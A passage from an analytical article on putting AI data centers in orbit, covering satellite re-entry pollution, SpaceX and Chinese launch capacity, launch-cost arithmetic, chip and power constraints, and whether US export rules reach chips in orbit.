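Old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entered each year. Their aluminum turned into fine particles that changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5°C and weakened the springtime ozone hole. A fleet of about 2.5 gigawatts would produce that much debris each year if its satellites weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt. A million 175-kilowatt satellites would produce 70 times as much, and nobody knows what effect that would have.

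More satellites also mean more close approaches, so each has to maneuver more often to avoid collisions. Training clusters would be at the greatest risk, because fragments from one damaged satellite could hit neighbors 100 meters away. Satellites that only do inference can fly farther apart.

### Launch capacity in the two countries

SpaceX made 165 orbital flights in 2025, according to Wall. Wood Mackenzie counts 324 launch attempts worldwide, so the rest of the world, including China, made about 159. The SpaceX flights all used the Falcon 9. Forethought expects the much larger Starship to carry 150 tonnes per flight when SpaceX reuses both stages.

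Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026, as Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) reports. In November, SpaceX caught the upper stage but lost the booster, which had aborted its return after a low-fuel alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. SpaceX had caught boosters three times before, but it has never recovered both stages from one flight, and it has not yet shown that it can refly an upper stage quickly and cheaply.

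The table shows how much computing power Starship could launch each year at 150 tonnes per flight, if it carried nothing else.

| Starship flights per year | Gigawatts at 10 kg per kilowatt | At 20 kg | At 40 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 (as many as SpaceX flew in 2025) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,095 (Forethought's slow scenario for 2031) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 11,000 (Musk's target for 2030) | 165 | 82 | 41 |

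American AI spending in 2026 is enough to build about 14 gigawatts of computing capacity on the ground. If Starship flew as often as Falcon 9 did in 2025, it could add 4% to 18% of that amount in orbit each year, before subtracting the flights that Starlink needs. Musk's target of 30 launches a day is 66 times SpaceX's 2025 rate, and little in the company's record suggests it could reach that target in four years. Forethought's slow scenario, in which Starship becomes quickly reusable in mid-2030, is a better guide. Since Forethought published the scenario in May, Starship has progressed faster than the group assumed, and it has already begun launching the new Starlink satellites.

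China is several years behind the United States. On July 10, 2026, it recovered the first stage of an orbital rocket for the first time, on the maiden flight of the Long March 10B (Billings, 2026, *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*). The reusable version lifts about 16 tonnes, according to iXBT, so launching 10,000 tonnes would take about 625 flights, compared with 67 for Starship. Forethought doesn't expect the Long March 9, which could carry 150 tonnes, before 2030.

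The private company LandSpace landed a booster in August and has since cleared all nine of its engines to fly again. According to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*, China has yet to reuse a recovered booster, and LandSpace is aiming for a launch price below 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) per kilogram. At $3,000 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of satellites that weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt would cost about $60 billion.

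### Which country orbit helps

An orbital data center needs as many chips as one on the ground. Live Trading News cites an Nvidia design with 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts, so one gigawatt takes about 400,000. Orbital computing therefore helps a country only if it has more chips than it can power on the ground. The United States could be in that position around 2030, when Goldman Sachs expects most American grids to have no spare capacity. But Forethought thinks chip production may be a tighter limit than power by the time launches are cheap. In that case, moving chips to orbit would add little to total American computing power.

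China has the opposite problem. Every chip it launched would be one fewer on the ground, where it has power to spare. Huawei's chips also use about twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's, which adds far more cost in orbit than on the ground. If a satellite needs 20 kilograms of mass per kilowatt, replacing one H200 with chips that draw an extra 700 watts would add 14 kilograms. Launching that extra mass would cost $42,000 at LandSpace's target price, while the extra electricity on the ground would cost about $3,700 over five years.

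Even for the United States, the effect should be small at first. BCG expects satellites to account for 10% to 15% of the world market for AI data centers, but only by 2040. A few gigawatts of inference in orbit by the early 2030s could free some ground sites for training, which would extend the American lead slightly.

A Chinese company might also want to rent chips in orbit, and it isn't clear that American export rules would stop it. The November 2026 rule covers chips that suppliers send to data centers outside the United States. A satellite is outside the country, but American export regulations have long said that launching a payload into space is not an export. If that applies here, the rule would not cover chips in orbit, just as it does not cover chips in a Virginia data center. Four satellites with 72 Rubin chips each would exceed the rule's limit on computing power. For now there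 is almost nothing in orbit to rent, and the main supplier would be SpaceX, an American company that Washington could regulate directly.
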